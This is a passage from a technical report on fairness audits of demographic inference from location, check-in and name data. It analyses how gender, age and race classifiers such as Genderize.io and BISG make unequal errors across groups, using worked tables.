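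Cross-trait audits run into the same conflict if the guessed trait is more common in one group than another. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through a calibrated score for a trait that 50% of one group and 30% of another have:

| | Group with 50% base rate | Group with 30% base rate | Group with 30% base rate, lower cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cut-off** | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
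| **True members missed** | 28.2% | 52.6% | 26.6% |
| **Non-members wrongly included** | 26.7% | 9.3% | 26.9% |
| **Precision** | 73.1% | 68.5% | 53.9% |

With a single cut-off, precision is similar in the two groups, but the classifier misses almost twice the share of true members in the group where the trait is rarer. A lower cut-off for that group makes the error rates nearly equal, but it also reduces precision there and lowers overall accuracy from 75.1% to 72.9%.

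Audits are hard to interpret when base rates differ. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide to Selecting Context-Appropriate Fairness* (2024) warns that we then can't tell from unequal error rates whether the cause is biased data or the base rates themselves. Gender is easier to audit than age because women make up about half of most racial groups. If one racial group is younger than another, even a well-calibrated age classifier will probably miss a larger share of the younger group's older members.

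### A cross-trait audit of Washington's transit riders

A study of Washington's transit system contains a small cross-trait audit, although its classifier used first names, not movement. In *Inferring Mobility of Care Travel Behavior From Transit Smart Fare Card Data*, Abdelhalim, Shuman and colleagues wanted to know whether women make more trips to places such as daycare centres, schools and grocery stores. The fare-card records did not include gender, so they looked up the first names on 1.9 million registered cards in Genderize.io, a commercial service that counts how many men and women have each name. For names it could not identify, they tried a US list of baby names.

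To check the guesses, they used a survey in which about 4,000 riders had reported their own gender and race. The guesses were right for 94% of them. The errors were uneven:

| Self-reported race | Women wrongly classified | Men wrongly classified |
|---|---|---|
| **White** | 7.4% (95 of 1,289) | 3.0% (40 of 1,341) |
| **Black** | 10.5% (35 of 332) | 6.6% (10 of 152) |
| **Asian** | 14.6% (19 of 130) | 6.4% (7 of 110) |
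| **Other** | 5.2% (10 of 191) | 4.5% (7 of 157) |

The error rate for Asian women was nearly five times that for white men. The survey included only 130 Asian women, so their true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 22%, but even 10% is well above the 3% for white men.

Abdelhalim and colleagues state in their text that average accuracy is 87% for Black and Asian names, but their counts give 91% for Black riders and 89% for Asian riders. The 87% figure is the average for Black and Asian women alone.

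The counts also show why it helps to break errors down by two traits at once. The guesses were wrong for 9.3% of Black riders and 5.1% of white riders. But 69% of the Black respondents were women, compared with 49% of the white ones, and women's names were harder to classify in every group. If both groups had equal numbers of women and men, the error rates would be 8.6% and 5.2%, so the different shares of women explain a little of the racial gap, but not most of it.

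A classifier based on movement could have similar gaps for different reasons. Abdelhalim and colleagues cite a study of phone records from Santiago, Chile, in which women's and men's movements differed more in deprived areas than in wealthy ones. If so, a program would presumably guess gender more accurately for residents of deprived areas. This is an inference from how people travel, not a measured error rate.

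### When the classifier makes no guess

Many tools' error rates are easy to misread because the tools leave people unlabelled when confidence is low. Abdelhalim and colleagues could have raised their accuracy by using only names with a confidence above 90%, but decided against it because this would have disproportionately excluded women and riders of colour. *Performance of name-to-gender inference*, which compares three commercial tools on names from many countries, similarly reports that stricter cut-offs exclude people from Asian countries especially often.

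Pipal and colleagues found an extreme example when they asked a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to guess voters' race from their names. It labelled only a quarter of Black voters and got 67% of those right, so it correctly identified just 17% of all Black voters. Recall for a group has to count people without a label as misses, or a tool can improve its score by skipping people who are hard to classify.

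### Age as a number

The Weibo method guesses age in years, so it has no confusion matrix. *What's my age?* (2018), a study of Twitter users, describes some of the usual measures, including the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between guessed and true age, and the share of guesses within ten years of the true age. Both can look good even when the errors are very uneven across ages. For example, a program that always guesses 30 is within ten years for everyone aged 20 to 40 but for no one younger or older.

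Good programs have a milder version of this problem. When the evidence about someone is weak, the guess with the smallest expected squared error is close to the average age. Suppose the average is 40 and the features explain a share $R^2$ of the variation in age. If ages and guesses are roughly normally distributed, people whose true age is $y$ will on average get a guess of

$$40+R^2\,(y-40)$$

With an $R^2$ of 0.5, which would be a good result, the program guesses an average age of 55 for 70-year-olds and 30 for 20-year-olds. Its guesses are still calibrated, because the people it guesses to be 55 are 55 on average. Some are 70, and others are 40 but travel like older people.

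Guesses that are too high for young people and too low for old people cancel out in an average error across all ages. An audit should therefore report the average error for each age group separately, with its sign.

*Ensemble Maximum Entropy Classification and Linear Regression for Author Age Prediction* (2016) found the pattern when guessing age from people's writing. The better of its two models was off by around 10 years on average and greatly underestimated the ages of people over 50. The paper suggests the main cause was a shortage of older people in the training data. Adding more would probably help, but guesses would still be pulled somewhat towards the average age as long as the features explain only part of the variation in age.

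### People whom the categories leave out

A classifier that can only answer "man" or "woman" gets every non-binary person wrong, so its recall for them is zero. Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023), in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, compared name-based guesses with the self-reports of 19,924 social science authors. Genderize.io misclassified 4.6% of them overall and all 139 non-binary authors.

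These errors also affect comparisons across other traits. Lockhart and colleagues found that 60% of the disabled people whose gender the tool got wrong were non-binary. This overlap explains only part of the tool's higher error rate for disabled people, because among cisgender people (those whose gender matches the sex recorded at their birth), the tool still made 60% more errors about disabled people than about others. An auditor who missed the overlap could easily attribute all of the errors to something about disabled people's names.

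A classifier that guesses only male or female gets every non-binary person wrong, which has a small but growing effect on its overall accuracy. In the Seattle travel surveys of Uğurel and colleagues, the share of respondents who described themselves as non-binary rose from 0.3% in 2017 to 2.0% in 2023. A two-gender classifier that was right about everyone else would therefore have been about 98% accurate in 2023.

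Adding "non-binary" as a third option would help little by itself, because the base rate is low. With scores as informative as those in the example above (an AUC of 0.70) and a base rate of 2%, the most accurate cut-off would identify fewer than one in a million of the non-binary people. The equal-recall cut-off would identify 64% of them, but about 96% of the people it labelled non-binary would be labelled wrongly.

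Researchers often leave non-binary people out of the data instead. *Nonbinary Systems* (2020), a paper about gender equity in planetary science, criticises studies for either assigning them the wrong gender or discarding them as uncategorisable. Discarding them raises the reported accuracy without improving the classifier.

Race classifiers have the same difficulty. Pipal and colleagues' sample included 2,000 voters who had described themselves as American Indian, multiracial or "Other". None of the tools could return any of those categories, so the main accuracy comparison excludes these voters.

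Even people who have a matching category may not be well described by it. Andrus and Villeneuve argue in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* that single labels for race or gender reduce complex and often fluid identities to a form that computers can use. No choice of error measure can solve that, but an audit can at least report people without a matching category in their own row, with a recall of zero.

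## How do differences in check-in behaviour lead to unequal errors?

Groups differ in how many of their members share locations, how many visits those members record and where they go. Researchers have measured several of these differences, but how much each one adds to a classifier's errors mostly has to be inferred, because none of the studies below also reports a demographic classifier's errors by group.

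### Who appears in the data

Check-in data leave out most people, and the gender mix of the people they include varies widely between countries. *Gender Matters! Analyzing Global Cultural Gender Preferences for Venues Using Social Sensing* (Mueller, Silva and colleagues, 2017) covers one week of Foursquare check-ins from 2014 in 15 countries. Men made up 85% of the users in Japan, 61% in the United States and 23% in Thailand. These check-ins were public because the users had posted them to Twitter. Many researchers collect Foursquare data this way, but *Tales of Two Cities* (Hu, Bigelow and colleagues, 2017) cites an estimate that only 20% to 25% of Foursquare accounts are linked to Twitter.

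Privacy settings can also skew a sample. Of the Bronx users whose gender annotators labelled for *I Don't Have a Photograph, But You Can Have My Footprints*, 38% were women, compared with 53% in the census. The study cites surveys in which 86% of women but only 74% of men kept their social-media profiles private. That difference alone would reduce women's share from 53% of the population to 38% of the visible sample. But women were also more likely to use Instagram (16% against 10%), which would raise their share.

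The study reports that correcting the observed share for all these differences gives 50%, but the survey figures it quotes don't seem to support this. Applying them to the observed 38% gives about 41%. They give 50% only if we start from the census share. Part of the gap may be chance, since the whole New York area had just 241 gender labels.

On Twitter, men and women geotag at almost the same rate. *Who Tweets with Their Location?* (Sloan and Morgan, 2015) found geotagged posts from 4.2% of men and 4.1% of women in a month of Twitter's free 1% sample. The true rates are probably higher, because a 1% sample includes only a few of each person's posts.

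The evidence on age seems to conflict. Sloan and Morgan found that geotaggers were slightly older than other users, averaging 21.6 years against 20.8. Pavalanathan and Eisenstein (2015), in *Confounds and Consequences in Geotagged Twitter Data*, found that geotaggers were about two years younger than people who only named a city in their profile. Sloan and Morgan relied on the few users who state an age, most of them very young, while Pavalanathan and Eisenstein estimated ages from first names.

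Both findings could be right if geotagging rises from the teens into adulthood and then falls. A 2013 Pew survey, quoted in *A scalable machine learning approach for measuring violent and peaceful forms of political protest participation with social media data*, fits this pattern. It found that 32% of social-media users aged 18 to 29 had location services on, compared with 34% of those aged 30 to 49, 26% of those aged 50 to 64 and 18% of those aged 65 and over.

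The best measurement for passive traces comes from *Leveraging Administrative Data for Bias Audits* (Coston, Lu and colleagues, 2020). The company SafeGraph supplied visit counts from about 47 million US phones, without identifying their owners. Coston and colleagues tested these counts on North Carolina's 2018 election, because voter records show who voted in person, at which polling place, and their age and race. They matched 539,607 voters to 558 polling places. They defined each polling place's coverage as the number of phones SafeGraph counted there on election day, minus the average for the days before and after, divided by the number of voters.

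Coverage fell as the share of voters over 65 rose (a rank correlation of −0.14) and as the share of non-white voters rose (−0.11). The same calculation for 40 ordinary weekdays never gave a correlation as negative as election day's for either trait.

These correlations are weak, but their combined effect is substantial. If an agency had distributed masks in proportion to SafeGraph's counts, the places with older and less white voters would have received 37% fewer than their turnout justified, and the places with younger and whiter voters 33% more. Phone ownership could explain much of the age gap, since 96% of Americans aged 18 to 29 had a smartphone in 2019 but only 53% of those over 65. It can hardly explain the racial gap, because ownership was 82% among white people and 79% among Black people. Coston and colleagues also warn that their result describes polling places and doesn't prove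 that an individual Black or older voter was less likely to appear in the data.

People missing from the data don't count as classification errors, so their effect on classifiers has to be inferred. One effect is that a classifier learns the wrong base rate. For example, a gender classifier might have an AUC of 0.70 and the same bell-shaped scores as in the earlier example. If it learns its most accurate cut-off from a sample that is 38% female, it will correctly identify 39% of women and 85% of men in a population that is 53% female. With a cut-off based on the population's base rate, it would correctly identify 70% of women and 58% of men.

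An analyst who knows the true share of women can correct the cut-off, but it is much harder to correct for differences between the women who appear in the data and those who don't. Women with private profiles may go to different places from women with public ones, and public data can't show whether they do.

### How much each person records

Suppose a classifier has to tell two equally large groups apart, and that each check-in gives it a little independent evidence. On a single check-in, the groups' average scores are 0.2 standard deviations apart. Over $n$ check-ins, the difference between the groups grows in proportion to $n$ but the random variation only in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, so the separation becomes $0.2\sqrt{n}$. With the cut-off halfway between the groups, the share of people classified correctly is

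$$\Phi\left(\frac{0.2\sqrt{n}}{2}\right)=\Phi\left(0.1\sqrt{n}\right)$$

The classifier guesses gender correctly 58% of the time with 4 check-ins and 84% of the time with 100. If younger people typically had 100 check-ins and older people 4, it would guess gender far more accurately for younger people, even if the places men and women visited differed by the same amount at every age.

Real check-ins are not independent. A man who dislikes sport will be missing from every stadium, and the fiftieth visit to the same office reveals almost nothing new. If the evidence from any two of a person's check-ins has a correlation of $\rho$, the share becomes

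$$\Phi\left(0.1\sqrt{\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}}\right)$$

Even a small correlation makes a big difference:

| Check-ins per person | Correct, independent evidence | Correct, correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58% | 57% |
| 24 | 69% | 61% |
| 100 | 84% | 62% |
| 400 | 98% | 62% |

With a correlation of 0.1, the gap between people with 4 and 100 check-ins shrinks from 26 points to 5. The independent case is therefore close to a worst case for unequal errors. The GPS experiments described earlier don't show how much the benefit of longer records differs between groups.

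The pattern of errors is more complicated when the number of check-ins is related to the trait being guessed. Suppose three quarters of the people with only 4 check-ins are men. The most accurate classifier would then label almost everyone in this group as a man and correctly identify fewer than 1% of the women. Men might therefore have higher recall than women even if they record fewer check-ins.

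There is only weak evidence on whether men and women differ in how much they record. Across the 15 countries that Mueller and colleagues studied, men were about 54% of users and made about 54% of the check-ins, so men and women checked in about equally often. But the data cover only one week and five kinds of venue, and include only one check-in per person at each venue. Users averaged just 1.4 check-ins, so a difference would be hard to detect.

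Rizwan, Wan and colleagues (2018), in *Using Location-Based Social Media Data to Observe Check-In Behavior and Gender Difference*, had far more data per person, with 852,560 Weibo check-ins by 20,634 people in Shanghai over three months. Women made 64% of the check-ins. Rizwan and colleagues conclude that women use Weibo more, but they don't report how many of the users were women, so it's unclear whether women check in more often, more women use the service, or both.

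None of these studies counts check-ins per person by age or race. Pavalanathan and Eisenstein come closest to showing how the collection method affects the amount of data per person. About 40% of people in their GPS-tagged sample had two messages or fewer, compared with 69% in the sample that relied on profile locations. A classifier tested only on GPS-taggers will therefore look more accurate than it would on people who post less.

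### How distinctive each group's movement is

Some groups are easier to tell apart than others. *I Don't Have a Photograph, But You Can Have My Footprints* compared groups by daily range, the greatest straight-line distance a person covers in a day. It used the longest weekday range, the typical weekday range and the typical range at night. Across these three measures, three minority groups and two cities, 8 of the 18 comparisons between white users and a minority group were statistically significant. Only one of the 18 comparisons between minority groups was significant, which is about what chance would produce.

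White users tended to have much longer maximum ranges, but all racial groups had similar ranges at night. The only significant gender difference was at night, when women's typical range was shorter than men's. The study suggests safety concerns as one possible reason.

If daily range were the only clue, a classifier would confuse Black and Hispanic users with each other more often than with white users. This inference is tentative because the minority groups may have been small, and a test on a small sample often misses a real difference. The median user had only one location point per day, and the study had to drop every day without at least two different locations, so its ranges describe the more active users.

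For age, *Learning Demographic-Conditioned Mobility Trajectories with Aggregate Supervision* compared the places visited by eight groups of smartphone users in Virginia and California. Men over 50 differed most from the other groups, while people in their thirties and forties were the most alike. A classifier would presumably make more mistakes about people in these middle brackets, because the age groups on either side of them visit similar places. Group size could explain part of the result, though, because the measure makes small groups look more distinctive than they are.

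With only two groups, the similarity between women's and men's movements is the same for both, so it can't by itself explain why one has lower recall. The weak link between gender and travel in Seattle therefore limits accuracy for both groups. The unequal errors must come from something else, such as a skewed sample or greater variety within one group.

An experiment on a different task suggests that equal amounts of data would not always bring equal accuracy. Pavalanathan and Eisenstein trained a program to guess which of ten US metropolitan areas a Twitter user lived in from the words in their messages. Among people with similar numbers of messages, the program was more accurate for men than for women at almost every level of use, and more accurate for people over 30 than for younger people. Older men mentioned more local names, especially sports teams, which gave the program better clues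 than young people's slang did. The direction of these gaps may not carry over to demographic classifiers, since the program guessed location from language. But the experiment does show that some people's records contain better clues than other people's records of similar size.

### Which venues are well described

How much a check-in reveals about a user depends on how its venue is described. Of 248 venues in São Paulo, Mueller and colleagues found 21 where men's and women's visits differed significantly. Among 29 nightclubs they analysed separately, men significantly favoured two, The Week and Bubu Lounge, and women favoured two others. Foursquare later classified The Week and Bubu Lounge as gay bars, but had not done so when the researchers collected their data. A classifier given only the category "nightclub" would have missed a strong clue about the men who went there.

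Venue categories can also lead a classifier to infer the wrong gender. In many countries, offices attracted significantly more men than women. But in Japan, one of the most popular "office" venues belonged to a Korean pop label, and its visitors may well have been fans, most of them women. A classifier that relied on the category could easily mistake these fans for male office workers.

Researchers often remove rare venues from the data. Mueller and colleagues dropped every venue with fewer than five check-ins. The study of the Virginia and California phone records kept only the most visited places and replaced all others with a single code meaning "somewhere else". This keeps the data manageable, but a small church or a club for retired people may be the best clue to a visitor's age or race. The phone-record study also found that its model reproduced the travel of each age and gender group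 better with named places than with categories.

Researchers sometimes have to guess which venue a person visited. Hu and colleagues had 233,046 Foursquare check-ins in New York. To get more, they counted any geotagged tweet within 30 metres of a venue as a visit to it, which brought the total to 1,028,016. More than three quarters of the "check-ins" were therefore guesses. Such guesses are probably least reliable in crowded areas. SafeGraph says in its documentation, quoted by Coston and colleagues, that visits to a Starbucks in midtown Manhattan are harder to measure than visits to one that stands alone in a suburb.

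Each of these problems is well documented, but their effect on different groups is inferred, because none of these studies checked whether the places that Black people or older people visit have worse descriptions. The Weibo method is a good candidate for such a check, because reviews were available for only some venues and nobody has reported whether men's and women's venues were equally likely to have reviews.

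### Wrong labels

Annotators in the Instagram study agreed less on ethnicity than on gender. The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.85 for gender in New York, 0.74 for ethnicity in Los Angeles and 0.68 for ethnicity in New York, just above the study's minimum of 0.67 for fair agreement. A third annotator or the researchers settled the disagreements, but the final labels could still be wrong.

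Annotators can also agree on the wrong label. Even after adjusting for Internet and Instagram use, the study found far fewer Hispanic users than expected from the census. Hispanic users didn't seem to post less or keep their profiles private more often, and annotators didn't disagree more over the label. The study therefore suggests that annotators may have seen many white Hispanic people simply as white.

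To correct for this, the researchers moved some of the white total to the Hispanic total, using the share of white Hispanic people in the census. Ethnic shares in 8 of 11 New York-area counties then did not differ significantly from the census, but a correction based on the census was likely to bring the figures closer to it. The correction also changed only the totals. Nobody knew which individuals were mislabelled, so a classifier trained on their labels would still learn the mistakes.

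Such mistakes can make an audit overstate or understate a classifier's errors. Suppose 30 of 100 people call themselves Hispanic and 70 call themselves white, but annotators label 10 of the 30 as white. A classifier that matched everyone's own answer would be marked wrong on those 10 people, so its measured recall for white people would be 88%. A classifier that copied the annotators would score 100% for both groups, even though it labelled a third of the Hispanic people as white.

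Official-looking records have the same problem. Commercial voter files include an estimate of race for people who didn't state it. Coston and colleagues cite a Pew study of five such files, which found that they recorded race correctly, on average, for 93% of white people, 72% of Hispanic people and 67% of Black people. North Carolina asks voters for their race, so its records are probably more accurate than that. An auditor elsewhere could easily mistake errors in the file for errors in a classifier.

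Labelling methods also leave some people out. Hu and colleagues used Genderize.io and kept only labels with a confidence of at least 80%, which left 7,001 of their 23,536 users, or 30%. A strict threshold changes the mix of backgrounds in the data and may also exclude people who behave differently. Sloan and Morgan could not identify a gender for 60% of the accounts in their geotagging data. Only 2.4% of these accounts geotagged a post, compared with about 4% of those they identified as male or female. Some of the unidentified accounts belong to businesses, which could explain part of the difference.

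### Behaviour that changes after training

The same type of venue can indicate a male user in one country and a female user in another. Football stadiums attracted significantly more men in seven of the countries that Mueller and colleagues studied, but more women in Turkey. Since 2011, Turkey had punished clubs with unruly fans by admitting only women and young children to their matches. Fenerbahçe, an Istanbul club, was under this penalty during the week of data collection, and its stadium accounted for 90% of the 2,536 stadium check-ins in Turkey.

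A classifier trained on that week would learn that people at football stadiums are probably women, and would tend to mislabel male fans once the penalty ended. One trained on an ordinary season would have mislabelled many of the women in the crowd during the ban. The reversal was measured, but these errors are a prediction, since nobody ran a classifier on the data.

Moving a classifier to another country could have a similar effect. Cafés attracted more women in Japan, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but more men in Brazil and Turkey. Universities attracted more men in Brazil, Japan, Thailand and Turkey, but more women in Saudi Arabia.

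Smaller changes happen every year. In Hu and colleagues' data from Rochester, New York, the share of check-ins at universities fell between May and August, when students were away. A classifier trained only on summer data would have fewer examples linking campus visits to young people, so it might miss more students in the autumn. Uğurel and colleagues don't report whether the poorer results for the 2023 Seattle survey were worse for some groups than others.

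### What more data would fix

Collecting more data can mean adding people or getting longer records for the same people, and the two help with different problems.

| Cause of errors | More people from the same source | More records per person |
|---|---|---|
| **Some groups rarely appear** | Partly: more examples, but the same skew | No |
| **Few check-ins per person** | No | Yes, if they add new evidence |
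| **Groups move in similar ways** | Only if the model has not yet learned the differences | Partly |
| **Poor venue descriptions** | Partly: rare venues gain visitors | Partly |
| **Wrong labels** | No | No |
| **Behaviour changes** | Only if the data are recent | Only if the data are recent |

Training a classifier on more people would help it learn what distinguishes a small group. But the 58% accuracy for someone with 4 check-ins assumes that the classifier has already learned exactly how the groups differ, so training it on more people would not raise that figure. More check-ins from that person would raise it, but if they are mostly repeat visits, the correlated example suggests that accuracy could level off at around 62%.

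When a group rarely appears in the data, researchers need to recruit people differently, or at least get a reliable count of who is missing. Coston and colleagues got such a count from voter records without collecting more phone traces. An analyst can then give more weight to the people who do appear, although this assumes that they travel like the missing members of their group.

Wrong labels are the clearest case where a larger sample doesn't help. If annotators label a third of Hispanic people as white, ten times as many photos will produce ten times as many of these mistakes, and the classifier will learn them more reliably. Asking even a few hundred of the users how they describe themselves would show how common the mistake is.

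## Whose race can be guessed from where they live and go?

Residence-based inference is the simplest way to guess a person's race from location data. It needs no labelled examples, and a census map is enough to work out whose race it will guess wrong.

An analyst can normally infer someone's home from their night-time positions in a passive trace, but needs another rule when the only data are check-ins or geotagged photos. *I Don't Have a Photograph, But You Can Have My Footprints* treated the census tract where each Instagram user had posted the most photos as their home area. (A tract is a small census area, typically of 4,000 people or fewer.) For some users, this was probably the area around their office or a favourite bar. If 80% of the home area's residents are Black, the analyst assigns the person an 80% probability of being Black. The analyst can keep this probability or label everyone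 in the area with its largest racial group. A fairness audit of mobility models in Texas also assigned race from home areas.

### How recall depends on the map

Suppose a city has $N_r$ residents of group $r$, and $n_{rj}$ of them live in area $j$, which has $N_j$ residents in total. If everyone gets the label of their area's largest group, the guess is right for members of $r$ who live where $r$ is the largest group, and wrong for all the others. So

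$$\text{recall}_r=\frac{1}{N_r}\sum_{j:\;r\text{ is largest}} n_{rj}$$

If the analyst keeps the probabilities, each member of $r$ in area $j$ gets a probability of $n_{rj}/N_j$ of belonging to $r$. The average over all members is

$$I_r=\sum_j \frac{n_{rj}}{N_r}\cdot\frac{n_{rj}}{N_j}$$

The isolation index, a common measure of segregation, is a group's share of the population in the area where its average member lives. So the more segregated a group is by this measure, the more its members' addresses reveal about their race.

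Here are two invented cities, each with 450 Black and 550 white residents in two areas of 500 people:

| | Areas 80% and 10% Black | Both areas 45% Black |
|---|---|---|
| **Recall for Black residents** | 89% (400 of 450) | 0% (0 of 450) |
| **Recall for white residents** | 82% (450 of 550) | 100% (550 of 550) |
| **Accuracy** | 85% | 55% |
| **Isolation index, Black residents** | 72% | 45% |
| **Isolation index, white residents** | 77% | 55% |

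In the first city, the method mislabels the 50 Black people in the mostly white area and the 100 white people in the mostly Black one. In the second, address is unrelated to race, and the method mislabels every Black resident. Recall in the first city is higher for Black residents, so inferring race from residence doesn't always favour the larger group. But a group that is outnumbered in every area has a recall of zero, even if it makes up 45% of the city.

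The size of the areas matters too. If each area of the second city consisted of all-Black and all-white blocks, you could guess everyone's race correctly from block-level figures. Merging areas can never raise a group's isolation index, so a home located by GPS will generally reveal more about race than one located to within several kilometres by call records.

Guessing that everyone belongs to the largest local racial group can work well. In 2021, the US Census Bureau argued that its published 2010 tables exposed individuals, because an attacker could use them to reconstruct people's records and infer their race. Francis and Wagner (2025) report in *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* that Francis got better precision and recall than this attack by assigning every resident the majority race of their block. In a revised analysis, the Bureau no longer counted people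 of their block's majority race as vulnerable. Among everyone else, its attack reached 95% precision only for a group making up 0.3% of the population.

### What an address reveals and what a surname adds

Most tests of residence-based inference also use surnames. The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It is still in use: *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms* (2026) applied it to voters in Los Angeles, because California does not record race when people register. For a person with surname $s$ who lives in area $g$, the probability of belonging to group $r$ is

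$$P(r\mid s,g)=\frac{p(r\mid s)\,q(g\mid r)}{\sum_{r'}p(r'\mid s)\,q(g\mid r')}$$

Here $p(r\mid s)$ is the share of people with that surname who belong to $r$, and $q(g\mid r)$ is the share of all members of $r$ who live in that area. Both come from the census. The formula assumes that, within a racial group, surname is unrelated to where people live. Imai, Olivella and Rosenman (2022), in *Addressing census data problems in race imputation*, point out that this assumption fails if, for example, Chinese and Vietnamese Americans have different surnames and live in different areas.

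With only two groups, the formula multiplies the odds from the home area by how much more common the surname is in one group than in the other. Census figures suggest that Smith is about 1.7 times as common among Black Americans as among white Americans. In an area that is 10% Black, the odds that a resident is Black are 1 to 9. For a resident named Smith, the odds become 1.7 to 9, a probability of 16%. The probability would exceed 50% only for a surname more than nine times as common among Black people as among white people.

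The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, uses BISG to look for discrimination in loans where lenders may not ask about race. In *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014), it tested the method on 190,435 mortgage applicants who had a reported race, and also tested each of the two clues by itself. These are the AUCs:

| Reported group | Address alone | Surname alone | Both (BISG) |
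|---|---|---|---|
| **Black** | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| **White** | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| **Hispanic** | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| **Asian or Pacific Islander** | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Address is a better clue to race than surname for Black applicants, but a worse one for the other three groups. For Hispanic and Asian applicants, it adds almost nothing to the surname. *Can We Trust Race Prediction?* (2023) similarly attributes the success of surname-only guesses for Asian people to distinctive surnames. In a separate comparison on mortgage data, *Assessing Fair Lending Risks Using Race/Ethnicity Proxies* (Zhang, 2018) also found that BISG, which combines surname and address, predicted reported race better than either alone.

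A location trace comes without a surname, so the first column is the one that applies to it. The CFPB's tables give no recall for address alone, but they do give the correlation $\rho$ between each applicant's address-based probability and their reported race. If the probabilities are calibrated and the group's base rate is $b$, the average probability given to its members is

$$I_r=b+(1-b)\rho^2$$

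This comes to about 88% for white applicants, 38% for Black applicants, 25% for Hispanic applicants and 18% for Asian applicants. These estimates are rough because the CFPB's probabilities were not perfectly calibrated. Its address-based probabilities implied that 8.1% of applicants were Black, above the reported 6.2%, probably because mortgage applicants are whiter than their neighbours. For Black applicants under BISG, the same formula gives 52%, while the CFPB's detailed counts imply about 58%. An error of that size would not change the order of the four groups.

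An app's users could differ from their neighbours in the same way mortgage applicants do. The address-based probabilities would then be miscalibrated for them too, even if every user's home were located correctly.

### BISG's errors by race

The CFPB lists how many applicants of each group fell into each probability band, which is enough to calculate recall and precision for any cut-off at the edge of a band.

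| Reported group | Recall, 50% cut-off | Precision, 50% cut-off | Recall, 80% cut-off | Precision, 80% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **White** | 96% | 95% | 88% | 97% |
| **Asian or Pacific Islander** | 82% | 80% | 73% | 85% |
| **Hispanic** | 79% | 80% | 65% | 87% |
| **Black** | 60% | 73% | 39% | 89% |

Black applicants have the lowest recall, although their AUC is slightly higher than that of white applicants. Part of the reason is that 41% of Black applicants had an estimated probability of being Black between 20% and 80%. Only 18% of Hispanic applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had such an uncertain score for their own group, presumably because their surnames are usually enough to identify it.

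A lower cut-off would therefore help many Black applicants. It would do less for the Hispanic applicants the method misses, since 15% of all Hispanic applicants got a probability below 10%.

The CFPB uses the probabilities directly instead of applying a cut-off, but it notes that some other practitioners use an 80% rule. A study by CRA, as reported in the trade magazine F&I and Showroom, tested that rule on other mortgage data and found recall under 25% for African Americans, well below the 39% in the CFPB's data. Recall at a given cut-off can therefore vary a lot between samples.

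Both tables slightly overstate the method's accuracy, because the CFPB first dropped 12% of applications, nearly all because the surname was not on the census list. BISG barely works for the smallest groups. The sample contained 248 American Indian or Alaska Native applicants. BISG gave 21 people a probability of at least 50% of being in that group, and only three of them were.

Tests on voters also find much lower recall for minorities than for white people. Argyle and Barber (2023), in *Misclassification and Bias in Predictions of Individual Ethnicity from Administrative Records*, compared guesses with the race voters had reported in Florida and North Carolina. Their guesses used party registration as well as surname and census tract, so their figures don't reflect name and address alone. Imai and colleagues tested guesses for about 38 million voters in six Southern states, including those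 two, and used census blocks, which are much smaller than tracts. Both teams assigned each voter the most probable racial category.

| Recall | Florida | North Carolina | Six states, standard BISG | Six states, improved version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **White** | 93% | 93% | 91% | 93% |
| **Hispanic** | 85% | 76% | 81% | 88% |
| **Black** | 67% | 66% | 73% | 82% |
| **Asian** | 53% | 66% | 50% | 70% |

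Imai and colleagues give two sets of results for standard BISG. The third column uses the set that they compare directly with their improved version. In the other set, recall for Black voters is only 64%.

Guesses that use home location are inaccurate for Asian voters, although surnames worked very well for Asian mortgage applicants. One reason is that census counts for small areas can contain false zeros. A fifth of the Asian voters lived in a block where the 2010 census had counted no Asian residents, while only 4% of Black voters and under 1% of white voters lived in a block with no counted residents of their own race. Some of these voters had moved in since the census, and the census may have missed others.

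BISG multiplies by a group's share of the local census population, so a share of zero gives a probability of zero, however distinctive the surname. In an example from Imai and colleagues, BISG assigns someone named Gutiérrez a zero probability of being Hispanic because the census recorded no Hispanic people where they live.

The surname dictionaries also lacked the surnames of 14% of Asian voters, compared with 7% of white voters and 3% of Black voters. These problems can't fully explain the errors, because Argyle and Barber used the larger tracts and still missed almost half of Florida's Asian voters. Asian people were only 2% of voters there, and a low base rate lowers recall, as described earlier.

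To remove the zeros, Imai and colleagues add one imaginary resident of each group to every block, along with the estimated races of the block's other voters. They also use bigger surname lists, first names and middle names. With these changes, the AUC is above 0.94 for each of the four main groups, and Imai and colleagues describe the quality of classification as effectively identical across them. That is true of AUC but not of recall, since the improved version still misses 30% of Asian voters and only 7% of white voters.

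First and middle names help predict race particularly for Black and Asian voters. In *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting* (2021), adding them to surname and address reduced the share of Black voters missed from 29% to 20%, and of Asian voters from 36% to 23%. For Hispanic voters, the share fell only from 30% to 25%. Someone who has only a location trace has none of these names.

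### People who live among other groups

The invented cities suggest that errors should fall on people who live among other groups. Argyle and Barber found this pattern in the voter files, where BISG was much more likely to misclassify such people, whom they call "local minorities".

For Black voters, the error rate closely followed neighbourhood income. BISG misclassified about half of them in tracts with a median income of $50,000 to $60,000, and nearly all of them in the wealthiest tracts, mostly as white. White voters showed the opposite pattern, with the highest error rate in the poorest neighbourhoods. The error rate for Hispanic voters also rose with income, but less steeply, while the rate for Asian voters stayed at around 50% at every income level.

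Argyle and Barber attribute this to the many surnames that Black and white Americans share, such as Brown and Johnson, which make the guess depend mainly on the neighbourhood. Hispanic and Asian surnames are more distinctive. A method without surnames would depend on the neighbourhood for everyone. If the explanation is right, Hispanic and Asian people in mostly white areas would presumably then face the same problem as Black people do under BISG, though the voter studies don't test this.

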